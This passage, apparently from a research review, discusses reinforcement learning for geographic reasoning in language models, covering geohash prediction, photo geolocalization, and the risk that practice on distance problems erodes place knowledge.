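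*ReaGeo*, by Cui, Ren and colleagues, combines written reasoning with reinforcement learning to turn addresses into geohashes, codes that usually start with the same characters for nearby places. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) also rewards answers that are close to the true location, but its model works from photographs, which contain clues that a text-only question lacks.

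The survey *Geospatial Representation Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar regions better than training on model answers. Some of its examples involve images, so the advantage may not hold for text. Nobody seems to have published results from reinforcement learning on everyday questions about landmarks, amenities and travel times.

Training on distance and direction problems would probably improve a model's calculation more than its knowledge of places. A program can generate any number of these problems with the coordinates supplied, and check every answer. But if the model doesn't know where a clinic is, a reward based on distance reflects only the size of its error, not the direction. The model would learn more from a sentence giving the clinic's address. Practice at calculation may also damage knowledge, as Truong and colleagues' fine-tuning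 on GPSBench suggested, so a developer would need to test the model on closed-book questions before and after training, including some about cities that the training left out.
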